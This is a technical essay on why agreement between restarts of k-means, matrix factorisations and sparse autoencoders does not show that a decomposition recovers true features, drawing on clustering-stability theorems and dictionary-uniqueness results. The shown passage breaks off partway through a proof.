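# Why reproducibility across restarts does not establish that a decomposition is correct

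## What agreement between runs measures

A decomposition describes data as a combination of learned parts, such as clusters of points, factors of a matrix, or directions in a space. Researchers use decompositions when nobody has labelled the parts. Most of the algorithms start from random numbers, and different starts can produce different decompositions. A common check is to run the same method several times on the same data and compare the results. If the runs agree, the parts seem to come from the data rather than from a particular random start. How strongly agreement supports that conclusion depends on what the runs have in common and what the comparison measures.

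### From k-means to sparse autoencoders

The simplest case is k-means, which sorts data points into K groups, where the user chooses K. Its objective is to minimise the average squared distance from each point to the nearest of K centres. The algorithm starts with K initial centres, usually random, and assigns every point to the closest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Von Luxburg (2010) notes in *Clustering stability*, a review of the theory, that the procedure generally stops at a local optimum, an arrangement that these steps cannot improve although a better one may exist. Which local optimum it reaches depends on the initial centres.

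Matrix factorisation allows a data point to have several parts at once. The data points are the columns of a matrix X, and the goal is to find two matrices A and F with X ≈ AF. The columns of A are the parts, and each column of F gives the amounts of those parts in one data point. k-means is the special case where every column of F has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For any invertible matrix M, the pair AM and M⁻¹F has the same product as A and F, so infinitely many factorisations fit equally well. Practical methods therefore add a condition, such as non-negative entries or a sparse F (one that is mostly zeros). A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the stated conditions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling the parts.

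A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that performs a sparse factorisation. Its data are usually activations, the vectors that another network, such as a language model, computes at one of its layers. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write its components as follows:

- encoder: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The function σ sets most entries of f(x) to zero. The TopK variant, for example, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty S multiplied by λ. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of active entries. Each entry of f(x), with its encoder row and decoder column, is one latent. The decoder columns form the dictionary, the number of latents is the width, and the average number of latents active per input is L0. The width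 is normally larger than the number of coordinates in x, often many times larger.

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Many researchers suspect that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, with far more directions than neurons, and that the activation on any one input is a sum of the few directions relevant to it. If they are right, a sparse factorisation could recover how the activations were formed, and the columns of the right A would be the true features. The hope behind SAEs depends on this hypothesis, which has critics. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, ask whether some representations are irreducibly multi-dimensional, in which case there is no single direction to recover.

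### What a restart changes

Two runs of a method can differ in their random start, in the sample of data, in hyperparameters such as K or the width, and in architecture. A restart changes only the random start. The word "stability" covers all of these, so they are easy to confuse. In the clustering literature, it mostly refers to stability under new data. Von Luxburg defines instability as the expected distance between clusterings of two independent samples, and treats the effect of random initial centres separately.

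Work on SAEs usually means restarts in the narrow sense. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random start) but on the same data in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, did the same, and note that the shared order probably makes the runs easier to match. Separately trained autoencoders can even share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same one, and they suspect that this partly explains an earlier success in matching latents across layers.

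Changing something other than the seed tests a different kind of robustness. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, vary the amount of training data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares the effects of changing the seed and changing the dictionary width. Of the 512 directions in its smallest dictionary, 91.8% had a match when only the seed changed, but just 59.2% had matches in all the larger dictionaries. A direction can therefore be robust to the seed and still depend on the chosen width.

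Anything that stays the same across runs can bias all of them in the same direction. This includes the objective, the architecture, the training recipe and the data, none of which a restart changes.

### Scoring agreement

Any sensible score for comparing two runs must first pair up their parts, because the parts have no natural order. Cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in the next. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this by shuffling the latents of a trained autoencoder. The shuffled autoencoder computes the same function from the same latents, but its weights look very different.

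Theorists usually compare two clusterings by their minimal matching distance. This is the smallest fraction of points whose labels differ between the two, over all possible relabellings of the second clustering. A distance of zero means the two clusterings are the same.

Song and colleagues propose the pairwise mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, for comparing dictionaries. It uses the absolute cosine between directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total absolute cosine, and the score is the average over those pairs.

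Take a first run that learned the perpendicular directions a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1). A second run learned b₁ = (0, 0.71, 0.71), b₂ = (1, 0, 0) and b₃ = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The cosines are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| a₂ | 0.71 | 0 | 0.60 |
| a₃ | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Both a₂ and a₃ are closest to b₁, but only one can be paired with it. The best pairing matches a₃ with b₁, a₂ with b₃, and a₁ with b₂, for a PW-MCC of (1.00 + 0.60 + 0.71)/3 = 0.77.

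A second family of scores drops the one-to-one rule and measures whether other runs contain anything similar to each latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate a latent's reappearance probability as the fraction of other runs that contain at least one direction with cosine 0.7 or more to it. In the example, all three directions of the first run reappear in the second, but b₁ is a blend that counts as the match for two of them. The choice of rule seems to matter less on real dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%.

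The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance. It is still a loose standard, since just under half of the squared length of one direction then lies along the other. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter score, counting a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions have the same best match, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the fraction of latents that meet this criterion, along with the average best cosine and the fraction whose best cosine is above 0.7. Ghosh and colleagues note that having the same best match is a weak condition by itself, because the best match can still point in a quite different direction.

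All of these scores compare latents only by direction, but latents also differ in when and how strongly they activate. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active on the same input, even when both autoencoders reconstruct their data perfectly. Under the same condition, two latents can also activate in exact proportion to each other while their decoder directions are perpendicular. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect in vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. Li subtracted one latent's contribution, separately subtracted that of its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the vision encoder's output. The two changes were nearly the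 same for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the vision encoder, layer and width. In a control that kept every decoder direction but shuffled the autoencoder's encoder rows among the latents, every pair had a decoder cosine of 1, but no pair produced nearly the same change.

Directions are still quite useful here. A rule requiring a decoder cosine of 0.96 and an encoder cosine of 0.71 mispredicted Li's outcomes for at most 3.4% of pairs. But the usual threshold is only 0.7, and a report that latents "recur" at that threshold doesn't establish whether they do the same thing.

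Low agreement can also mislead, because runs can recover the same structure but differ in their individual latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 known directions, 20 of them lying in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the runs recovered the plane but represented it with different axes.

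### The inference, and two senses of "correct"

Researchers draw conclusions of different strengths from agreement between runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) draws a modest one. Its researchers trained a 15-latent autoencoder from five seeds, matched 93.3% of latents on average, and concluded that their taxonomy of reasoning steps comes mainly from the geometry of the activations rather than the seed. Song and colleagues go a little further, arguing that a feature that recurs across runs is more likely to be a stable abstraction learned from the data than an artefact of one run. Lim and colleagues hold that stability lets an observer credibly build an understanding of a language model's internal representation.

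Agreement between runs shows that the parts do not depend on the seed, which is close to true by definition. The further conclusion that the parts are true features holds only if nothing else the runs share could have produced the same parts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) calls for evaluation metrics that separate what a network learned in training from artefacts of its data or architecture. Such artefacts persist through any number of restarts, because the runs share the same data and architecture.

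Ghosh and colleagues compare a run on all the data with a run on a random fraction of it. They prove that the two dictionaries converge as the data grow if four conditions hold: both runs optimize the same objective, the objective measured on each sample approaches its value on the whole population, training comes close to the best solution, and that best solution is unique up to reordering. None of these conditions requires the best solution to match the true features, so both runs can converge to the same wrong dictionary.

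In one sense, a dictionary is correct if it recovers the directions that generated the data. Researchers can check this in synthetic tests, where they chose those directions themselves. Song and colleagues apply the PW-MCC formula with the true dictionary in place of the second run and call the result GT-MCC, for ground truth. With 160 latents for 80 true features, GT-MCC was 0.95 and PW-MCC only 0.77, so the runs scored higher on correctness than on consistency. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the spare latents, which give each run several good candidates for the same feature. The definitions also contribute, since GT-MCC averages over the best 80 latents and PW-MCC over all 160.

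In the other sense, a decomposition is correct if it finds what the network itself uses. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* separates "features of the activations" from "features of the model" and illustrates the difference with a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose later layers read colour and shape independently. A dictionary with one latent for each of the four combinations needs only one active latent per input, whereas colour and shape need two, so a sparse objective favours the combinations. In larger spaces the separate attributes can be the sparser choice, and the network might be using the combinations instead. The activations at one layer do not show which of the two the later layers read. Every restart trains on those same activations, so agreement between restarts does not show it either. For a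 different reason, the disagreement they found between seeds, Paulo and Belrose advise treating SAE latents as a useful way to divide up activation space and not as a list of features "truly used" by the model.

### Errors of the same kind and identical errors

If a method's bias makes every run go wrong, agreement between runs may rise or fall, depending on whether the runs learn the same wrong latents or different latents with the same kind of error.

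Suppose the true features are three perpendicular directions, t₁, t₂ and t₃, and each run gets one latent wrong by pointing it halfway between two of them. Run 1 blends t₁ and t₂ where it should have t₁ alone, and run 2 blends t₂ and t₃ where it should have t₂ alone. Each run scores (0.71 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.90 against the truth, and they score 0.80 against each other. If run 2 instead makes exactly the same error as run 1, both still score 0.90 against the truth, but they score 1.00 against each other. Song and colleagues observed in their synthetic experiments that PW-MCC served as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC. That bound can hold when runs make different errors, but it fails when they make the same ones.

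In clustering, too, the same mistake can make runs disagree on one dataset and agree on another. If the data form two equal, well-separated groups and the user asks for three, k-means has to split one of them. Von Luxburg reports a proof that, for two such groups on a line and a suitable random initialisation, the algorithm splits each group about half the time. Two runs that split different groups in half disagree on half of all points, which exposes the mistake. If one group is much larger, splitting it is clearly the best way to place a third centre, and a version of k-means that always finds the best solution will split it every time. The minimal matching distance between runs is then close to zero, even though the number of clusters is just as wrong.

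Sparse autoencoders can make errors that differ between runs or errors that recur in every run. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a latent for words starting with "S" that doesn't activate on "short" because a latent for that specific word activates instead. If the "S" latent missed "short" in one run and "small" in another, its activations would differ between the runs, and an activation-based score would reflect the difference. If it missed "short" in every run, the runs would agree on that word even though all of them had the same error.

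## Clustering theorems: stable solutions with the wrong number of clusters

k-means needs the number of clusters, K, before it can start, and its objective cannot supply one. An extra centre never makes the best achievable fit worse, so the objective always favours more clusters. Many researchers choose K by stability instead: they try several values and keep the one whose clusters change least between runs. Learning theorists have worked out a good deal about when this succeeds, and their theorems show how runs can agree on a wrong answer.

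### Choosing K by stability

Von Luxburg describes the usual procedure for using stability to choose the number of clusters, K. For each K from 2 up to some maximum, the researcher makes several perturbed copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding a little noise, and clusters each copy into K clusters. The instability of K is the average distance between these clusterings, and the researcher picks the K with the lowest instability.

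Four equal groups of points at the corners of a square show why this might work. With K = 2, a horizontal cut and a vertical cut are equally good, so some samples will produce one and some the other. With K = 5, the algorithm has to split one of the four groups, and which one depends on the sample. Only K = 4 gives the same clustering for every sample.

A perturbation that is too large can destroy the clusters, and one that is too small gives trivial stability, because the algorithm returns the same result every time, whatever K is. A restart is at the small end of this range because it leaves the data unchanged. Two restarts can give different results only if the optimiser stops at different points.

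Raw instability also depends on K itself. Von Luxburg computed it for points spread evenly over a square, which have no clusters at all, and it still rose with K. Choosing the lowest raw value can therefore favour a small K for reasons unrelated to the data. A common correction uses null data, which cover the same range as the real data but have no cluster structure:

normalised instability = instability on the real data / instability on the null data

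The null data can be uniform random points, or the original data with each coordinate shuffled separately across the data points, which keeps the values of every coordinate but breaks the relations between them. Some researchers shuffle the cluster labels instead of the data, and others replace the division with a significance test. Von Luxburg reports that in her experience normalisation often made no difference, though she had not studied this thoroughly and knew of no convincing study comparing the protocols. Even a good null comparison can show only that the data have more structure than the null data, not that they have K clusters.

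### A unique best solution guarantees stability

The most damaging result dates from 2006, when Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, analysed what happens to stability as the sample grows. They compare two clusterings by drawing two random points. The distance between the clusterings is the probability that one of them puts the two points in the same cluster and the other puts them in different clusters. For an algorithm A, a data distribution P and a sample size n, they define

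stab(A, P, n) = E[ d(A(S₁), A(S₂)) ]

Here S₁ and S₂ are independent samples of n points from P, A(S) is the clustering that A produces from sample S, and d is the distance. The algorithm is stable on P if this quantity goes to zero as n grows. (Despite its name, stab is low when the algorithm is stable.)

This definition does not require the clusters to be good. Ben-David and colleagues point out that any algorithm with a constant output, such as one that always puts all the data into one cluster, is stable on every distribution. Every run gives the same result because the data do not affect the output.

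Their main theorem is about algorithms that do use the data. The algorithm must find the lowest value of its objective on the sample, and its solutions must approach the best possible value on the whole distribution as the sample grows. k-means with a perfect optimiser meets both conditions for data in a bounded region. Any algorithm that meets both conditions is stable if the objective has a unique minimiser on the whole distribution.

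"Unique" has a precise meaning here. Call the best clustering C\*. It is the unique minimiser if every clustering whose objective is close to the best value is itself close to C\*. More exactly, for any distance η > 0 there must be a margin ε > 0 such that every clustering within ε of the best value is within η of C\*. Given this, the proof is short:

1. Pick a small distance η and a small probability δ. Uniqueness supplies a margin ε for η.
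2. For a large enough sample, the algorithm's clustering comes within ε of the best value with probability greater than 1 − δ. It is then within η of C\*.
3. In the remaining cases, the distance to C\* is at most 1, because distances are probabilities. The expected distance to C\* is therefore at most η + δ.
4. Two clusterings from independent samples are no further apart than the sum of their distances to C\*. Their expected distance is at most 2(η + δ).
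5. Since η and δ can be as small as one likes, the instability goes to zero.

The true clusters appear nowhere in this argument. The runs agree because each ends up near C\*, the clustering that minimises the objective. If the user asked for the wrong K, C\* is the best clustering with that K, and the runs converge on it. The result of Ghosh and colleagues for sparse autoencoders relies on a unique best dictionary in the same way, and it likewise does not show that this dictionary is the true one.

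Ben-David and colleagues also proved that symmetry in the data can make the algorithm unstable. A symmetry is a map, such as a reflection, that preserves all distances and probabilities. Suppose that the objective has N distinct minimisers and that some symmetry turns each of them into a different clustering. For large samples, there is at least one minimiser that the algorithm lands near with probability 0.9/N or more. The symmetry maps the samples that lead there to equally probable samples that lead to a different clustering. The probability that two independent samples give clearly different clusterings therefore does not shrink to zero as n grows.

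They conjectured that having several minimisers causes instability even without a symmetry, and von Luxburg states the k-means result without assuming one. The number of minimisers usually depends more on the symmetry of the data than on the number of clusters. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so with enough data a perfect optimiser should be stable for nearly every K. The example of the square with four equal groups is persuasive partly because it is so symmetric.

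Ben-David and colleagues prove results for spectral clustering, which groups points using the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix, that are similar to the k-means theorem. They also explain why these results don't conflict with supervised learning, where stability under resampling is desirable. Someone who trains a classifier cares about its error rate, so two different classifiers with the same error rate are equally good. But people who cluster data want to interpret the clusters, so it matters which of several equally good solutions the algorithm returns.

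### Two groups and three centres

Ben-David and colleagues give an example you can work out by hand. The data are spread uniformly over the intervals [0, 4] and [12, 16], with half the probability in each. There are obviously two clusters, but suppose the user asks for three.

The average squared distance from a uniform interval of length L to its midpoint is L²/12. That is 4/3 for an interval of length 4 and 1/3 for an interval of length 2. One way to place three centres is to leave the left interval whole and cut the right one in half, which gives centres at 2, 13 and 15. The cost is

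½ × 4/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 5/6

Cutting the left interval instead gives centres at 1, 3 and 14 and the same cost of 5/6. These are the only two optimal solutions, and the reflection x ↦ 16 − x exchanges them. Some samples will favour one solution and some the other, so K = 3 is unstable, and the stability criterion so far works as intended.

Now move a little probability from the left interval to the right one. If the left interval has a share w, the costs become 1/3 + w for cutting the right interval and 4/3 − w for cutting the left:

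| Share of the left interval | Cost of (2, 13, 15) | Cost of (1, 3, 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 49% | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| 40% | 0.733 | 0.933 |

At any share below 50%, (2, 13, 15) is the unique best solution, so K = 3 is stable by the theorem. The data still have two clusters, and their shape has hardly changed.

As the sample grows, the runs become less likely to expose the mistake, because they agree more often even though K is still wrong. Suppose the share is 49%. By a normal approximation, about 45% of samples with 100 points favour cutting the left interval, although cutting the right one is better for the distribution as a whole. Two such samples therefore lead to different solutions about half the time. The proportion favouring the left cut falls to about 10% with 10,000 points and is practically zero with 100,000.

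Restarts would not reveal the problem even at 100 points, because each sample almost always has a single best solution and a perfect optimiser would return it on every restart. The disagreement appears only when someone draws new data.

Data drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1 are a more extreme case, because they contain no clusters. For every K, the unique best k-means solution cuts the interval into K equal pieces. With enough data, a perfect optimiser is therefore stable at K = 2, 5 and 50.

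A solution with too few clusters can be just as stable. If the data form three groups and two of them are closer to each other than to the third, the best solution for K = 2 merges the close pair, and a perfect optimiser will find that solution every time.

### Comparing how fast the instability disappears

These results were puzzling because many researchers had found stability useful in practice. Shamir and Tishby, in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples*, described this as an open question and tried to resolve it. They argued that instability may go to zero for every K, but faster for some values than for others, and that these differences can remain informative at any sample size. They proved this rigorously only for one toy example. In *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering*, they then proved it for k-means on a broad class of distributions, still assuming a perfect optimiser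 and a unique best solution.

The trick is to multiply the instability by the square root of the sample size. The average of n dice rolls behaves similarly. Its deviation from 3.5 shrinks to zero as n grows, but the deviation multiplied by √n keeps a typical size, which depends on the dice. For k-means, the rescaled instability also settles at a typical size, and this size depends on K. Von Luxburg gives the limit in the following form:

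√n × instability → Σ ∫ ( V_ij / ‖c_i − c_j‖ ) p(x) dx

The sum is over pairs of clusters i and j, and each integral is taken along the boundary between them. V_ij describes how much the boundary fluctuates as the centres c_i and c_j vary randomly, and p(x) is the density of the data at point x on the boundary. Instability comes from points that change sides when a boundary moves slightly, and there are more of these points when the boundary goes through a dense region than a sparse one.

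This is enough to correct the result in the example with two intervals. For K = 2, the boundary is at 8, in the middle of the empty gap. Moving it slightly reassigns no points, so the rescaled instability is zero. For K = 3, a second boundary lies at 14, in the middle of the right interval, where the density is high. The rescaled instability is then positive, so K = 2 correctly has the lower instability.

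Shamir and Tishby also bounded the chance of ranking two values of K in the wrong order. If one value has R times the rescaled instability of the other, with R above 3, the chance is at most (0.3 + 3 log R)/R for large samples. The bound is loose for moderate R, but it is about 14% for R = 100 and doesn't increase with sample size. They emphasise that the theorem concerns only how reliably a researcher can identify the most stable K. It doesn't guarantee that this K is a good choice in other respects.

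In Shamir and Tishby's simulations, the most stable K sometimes matched the number of groups and was sometimes smaller. They drew samples from three Gaussians (bell-shaped groups) on a line and averaged the rescaled instability over 1,000 trials. When the groups were well separated, K = 3 was the most stable choice. As the groups moved closer together, the density at their boundaries rose, and K = 2 eventually became more stable. K = 2 was also the most stable when all three groups were separate but one was further away than the others. Shamir and Tishby think K = 2 is a reasonable answer for such data because the groups form a hierarchy, but the user may want the finer level.

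The rescaling argument helps a researcher who compares several values of K, but not one who runs a method at a single setting and concludes from nearly perfect agreement that the result is right. With a lot of data, the raw agreement is nearly perfect for both the right K and the wrong K. There is also no general rule for how much data this takes. Shamir and Tishby prove that for any sample size, there is a distribution on which K = 3 eventually becomes stable, yet at some sample size at least that large, two clusterings still differ by more than 1/4 with probability at least 1/3.

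### Boundaries in dense and sparse regions

Most people expect gaps in the data between clusters, so stability would be a good sign if it meant that cluster boundaries lie in sparse regions. *Relating clustering stability to properties of cluster boundaries* (Ben-David and von Luxburg, 2008) shows that boundaries in sparse regions lead to stability, but that a clustering can also be stable when its boundaries pass through dense regions.

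They draw a narrow tube of width γ around the boundaries of the best clustering. Suppose that the boundaries found from a sample stay within γ of the best ones with probability at least 1 − δ. Then

instability ≤ 2δ + (probability of a data point falling in the tube)

If few points lie near the boundaries, the clustering must be stable. But Ben-David and von Luxburg constructed stable clusterings whose boundaries pass through dense regions, so stability does not imply that the boundaries lie in sparse ones. Von Luxburg explains that the data are arranged so that the centres vary in a direction parallel to the boundary. If two centres move the same distance in the same direction along the boundary, the line halfway between them stays where it was, and no point changes cluster.

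Von Luxburg considers these counterexamples rather artificial and thinks that stable boundaries usually lie in sparse regions. She may well be right about typical data, but a boundary in a sparse region only shows that the algorithm has not cut through a group. The algorithm may still have merged several groups, since the boundaries around merged groups also run through sparse regions.

### Jumping and jittering

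All of these theorems assume a perfect optimiser. Real k-means can get stuck in a local optimum, and researchers rerun it from new random starts to check for this. In *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) studied the algorithm used in practice. They treated the data as infinite, so that only the initial centres vary between runs, as they do in restarts.

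Their key observation is that centres tend to stay in the group where they start. If the groups are well separated and each one receives at least one initial centre, the final clustering depends mainly on how many initial centres each group received. With as many centres as groups, each group must receive exactly one. With one extra centre, some group receives two, and which group that is can vary between starts. The runs then disagree, which reveals that K is too large.

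Bubeck and colleagues proved this for two Gaussians on a line with equal spread σ. In one result, the two groups contain 20% and 80% of the data, and their means are 7σ apart. If the two initial centres each start within 2.5σ of a different mean, they stay there throughout, and k-means with K = 2 is stable. For K = 3, the means are 14.5σ apart, and the extra centre is assumed to be equally likely to start in either group. About half the runs then end with two centres in the small group, and about half with two in the large one.

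On the same data, a perfect optimiser would split the large group every time, as in the earlier example with unequal groups, so its solution would look stable at the wrong K. Real k-means optimises badly, which makes its solutions unstable at this K and so reveals the mistake.

The result assumes that the initialisation gives equal odds for the extra centre, and one that favoured the large group would produce more agreement. The argument also requires every group to receive a centre, which picking K random data points does not ensure. With equal groups, the chance that K random points all fall in different groups is 50% for K = 2, 9% for K = 4 and 0.04% for K = 10. Bubeck and colleagues therefore analyse a procedure that picks a larger number of random points (about K log K for equal groups), runs one step of k-means, and discards the centres that attract few points. From the remaining centres,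 it keeps one at random and then repeatedly adds the one furthest from those already kept. They prove that, for sufficiently separated Gaussians on a line, this places at least one centre in each group with high probability.

Von Luxburg connects these results to the earlier ones by distinguishing "jittering" from "jumping". In jittering, one solution shifts slightly because the centres differ a little between samples. In jumping, the algorithm lands in a different optimum, usually because it started from different centres. Shamir and Tishby's rescaled instability measures jittering, while the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues concerns jumping. Von Luxburg expects jumping to have the larger effect in practice, since two optima usually disagree on many more points than two slightly shifted versions of one solution. Restarts on fixed data involve no jittering from sampling, so any substantial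 disagreement between them comes from jumping.

Von Luxburg, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, later called its negative half "an artifact of the idealized clustering scenario". That half assumes a perfect optimiser, which cannot jump between local optima and so is stable whenever the best solution is unique. Real k-means can end in different local optima, so a unique best solution does not guarantee stability. She thinks the other half, that symmetric data cause instability, also applies to real k-means, because symmetric starting positions lead to the different symmetric solutions.

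I think the word "artifact" goes too far, because good practice brings real k-means closer to the ideal.

 

Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, point out that practitioners rarely trust a single random start. Practitioners use k-means++, which chooses good initial centres, and keep the best of many runs. This makes the result nearly deterministic, and Mourer and colleagues seldom saw jumping in their experiments even when K was too large. Under those conditions, resampling a large dataset is trivially stable again, much as the 2006 theorem predicts, because better optimisation removes the disagreement that would have exposed a wrong K.

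### Too few clusters, and too many to count

Even with real k-means and ordinary random starts, the favourable results cover only the case where K is correct or too large. If K is too small, some groups receive no initial centre and the centres move between groups. The argument of Bubeck and colleagues then no longer applies, and runs may agree or disagree.

Von Luxburg illustrates this with three Gaussians centred at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7), each with unit variance. With K = 2, k-means has to merge two of the groups. When all three groups are the same size, it nearly always merges the top two, so the runs agree even though the number of clusters is wrong. When the top right group has 60% of the data and the others have 20% each, k-means sometimes merges the top two and sometimes the left two.

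Merging two groups with shares a and b at distance D adds ab/(a + b) × D² to the k-means objective. For the equal groups, merging the top pair adds 16.7 and merging the left pair adds 32.7. For the unequal groups, the increases are 15 and 19.6. A perfect optimiser would therefore merge the top pair in both datasets. In practice, k-means restarts agree on one dataset and disagree on the other because the group sizes differ, although K = 2 is equally wrong for both.

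This example matters most for the inference from restarts, because it does not require a perfect optimiser, an infinite sample or unusual geometry. It also shows that the true K is not always the most stable one, as Bubeck and colleagues themselves say. They also note that when K approaches the number of data points, nearly every point becomes its own cluster and the result is trivially stable.

Because k-means represents each cluster by a centre, it suits compact groups. If the true clusters are long and thin or have complicated shapes, no value of K represents them well, and von Luxburg concludes that choosing K by stability also fails. She adds that the exact K may matter less in such cases, since k-means can only split each true cluster into pieces.

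The favourable results also apply only to small numbers of clusters, about ten rather than a hundred. With many clusters, one badly placed boundary has little effect on the total instability, so other factors can mask it. The initialisation is also more likely to leave some group without a centre. Von Luxburg considers the question of whether a dataset has 100 or 105 clusters very difficult and "pretty useless". Sparse autoencoders often have thousands of latents and a different objective, so these theorems give little reason to expect that disagreement between restarts will reveal a wrong width.

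### Attempts to repair the criterion

Mourer and colleagues tried to fix the weakness for small K by requiring not only that a clustering be stable, but also that none of its clusters have a stable partition. If a cluster contains two merged groups, clustering it again will separate them reliably, which shows that K was too small.

Their score, called Stadion, is the stability of the whole clustering minus the average stability inside its clusters. They add random noise to the data rather than resampling, because resampling a large dataset changes too little. They increase the noise gradually until a single cluster becomes the best description. At each noise level, they compare the clustering of the noisy data with the original clustering. They repeat the procedure inside every cluster, splitting it into 2 to 10 parts.

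They demonstrate Stadion on three groups, two of which are close together. At moderate noise, K = 1, K = 2 and K = 3 are all perfectly stable, so ordinary stability cannot choose between them. Stadion selects K = 3 because the clusters for K = 1 and K = 2 contain stable subclusters, whereas those for K = 3 do not. It also selected K = 1 on all five artificial datasets without clusters, including uniform points in a cube. Ordinary stability can't identify such datasets, because a single cluster is always stable.

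In a benchmark of 73 artificial datasets with k-means, the main version of Stadion found the true K on 50. Two older stability methods found it on 45 and 20. An index that uses distances within and between clusters instead of stability found it on 53. Mourer and colleagues put more weight on how well the selected clusters matched the true ones, and by that measure Stadion had a slightly better average rank than the distance index, 6.0 against 6.6. Stadion improved on the older stability methods, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers chose artificial datasets on which the algorithms could find good clusters, and they preprocessed most of their seven real datasets because the original features seldom had a cluster structure.

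Stadion also requires the algorithm to cut through dense regions when the data has no clusters, so that noise makes the cuts unstable. For example, single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, may instead split off one outlying point and leave everything else together. Mourer and colleagues do not think their method can evaluate single linkage.

Ben-David (2015), in *Clustering is Easy When ... What?*, describes the theoretical conclusions about choosing K by stability as "mainly negative". The paper also reviews a different condition, approximation stability, which does connect the objective to the right answer. A dataset meets it if every clustering whose objective value is within a certain factor of the target clustering's value is also close to the target. A low objective value is then evidence of correctness, and a single run that reaches one would be enough.

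The condition assumes that the objective favours the target over every substantially different clustering, which is what agreement between runs was supposed to establish. It is also demanding, because the efficient algorithms that Ben-David reviews require very wide separation. For all but a small fraction of points, the next closest centre must be further away than the point's own centre by at least 20 times the average distance between a point and its centre. A researcher who doesn't know the target clustering cannot check directly whether the data meet the condition.

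## When sparse dictionaries are unique, and when the unique answer is the true one

The clustering theorems connect stability to a unique best solution, but they do not show that this solution matches the true clusters. A stronger result for sparse dictionaries provides the best theoretical case for stability. Under certain conditions, the only dictionary that can reconstruct the data from a few columns at a time is the one that generated the data. Runs that meet these conditions agree because they have all found that dictionary.

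Researchers who learned sparse dictionaries from small patches of natural images kept finding similar striped patterns, even with different algorithms and image collections. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, take this as a hint that such features may be canonical and work out when data determine a dictionary.

### The spark condition

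Suppose that every data point is x = Af. The matrix A has m rows and d columns, one column per true feature. The vector f is k-sparse, which means that at most k of its d entries are nonzero. Before asking whether the data determine A, it helps to ask whether A and x determine f. They do if A satisfies the spark condition:

if Af = Af′ for two k-sparse vectors f and f′, then f = f′

The difference between two k-sparse vectors has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition fails exactly when some set of 2k or fewer columns is linearly dependent. The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, so the condition is equivalent to spark(A) > 2k.

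A dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has spark 3, because no two columns are parallel but the third is the sum of the first two. The condition holds for k = 1 but fails for k = 2, because the point (1, 1) could then be the third column alone or the sum of the other two.

Any m + 1 columns in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with more columns than dimensions can satisfy the condition only if m is at least 2k. Garfinkle and Hillar show that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies it. But checking a particular matrix is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large dictionaries.

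### The uniqueness theorem

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves the theorem that Song and colleagues base their case on. There is a set of N = k × C(d, k)² sparse vectors, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k columns out of d, with the following property. If A satisfies the spark condition and generates one data point from each vector, then any dictionary with d columns that reconstructs all the points exactly, using at most k columns for each, is the same as A except for the order and scale of its columns. Song and colleagues' version of the theorem requires both dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition, but the original requires it only of A.

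Most of the proof is a counting argument:

1. The data include k × C(d, k) points for each choice of k columns of A, arranged so that any k points from the same choice are linearly independent.
2. Suppose that a second dictionary B also reconstructs every point. B offers only C(d, k) choices of columns, so among the points from one choice in A, at least k must share a choice in B.
3. Those k points span the whole subspace of their k columns of A. They also lie in the span of k columns of B, so the two subspaces are identical.
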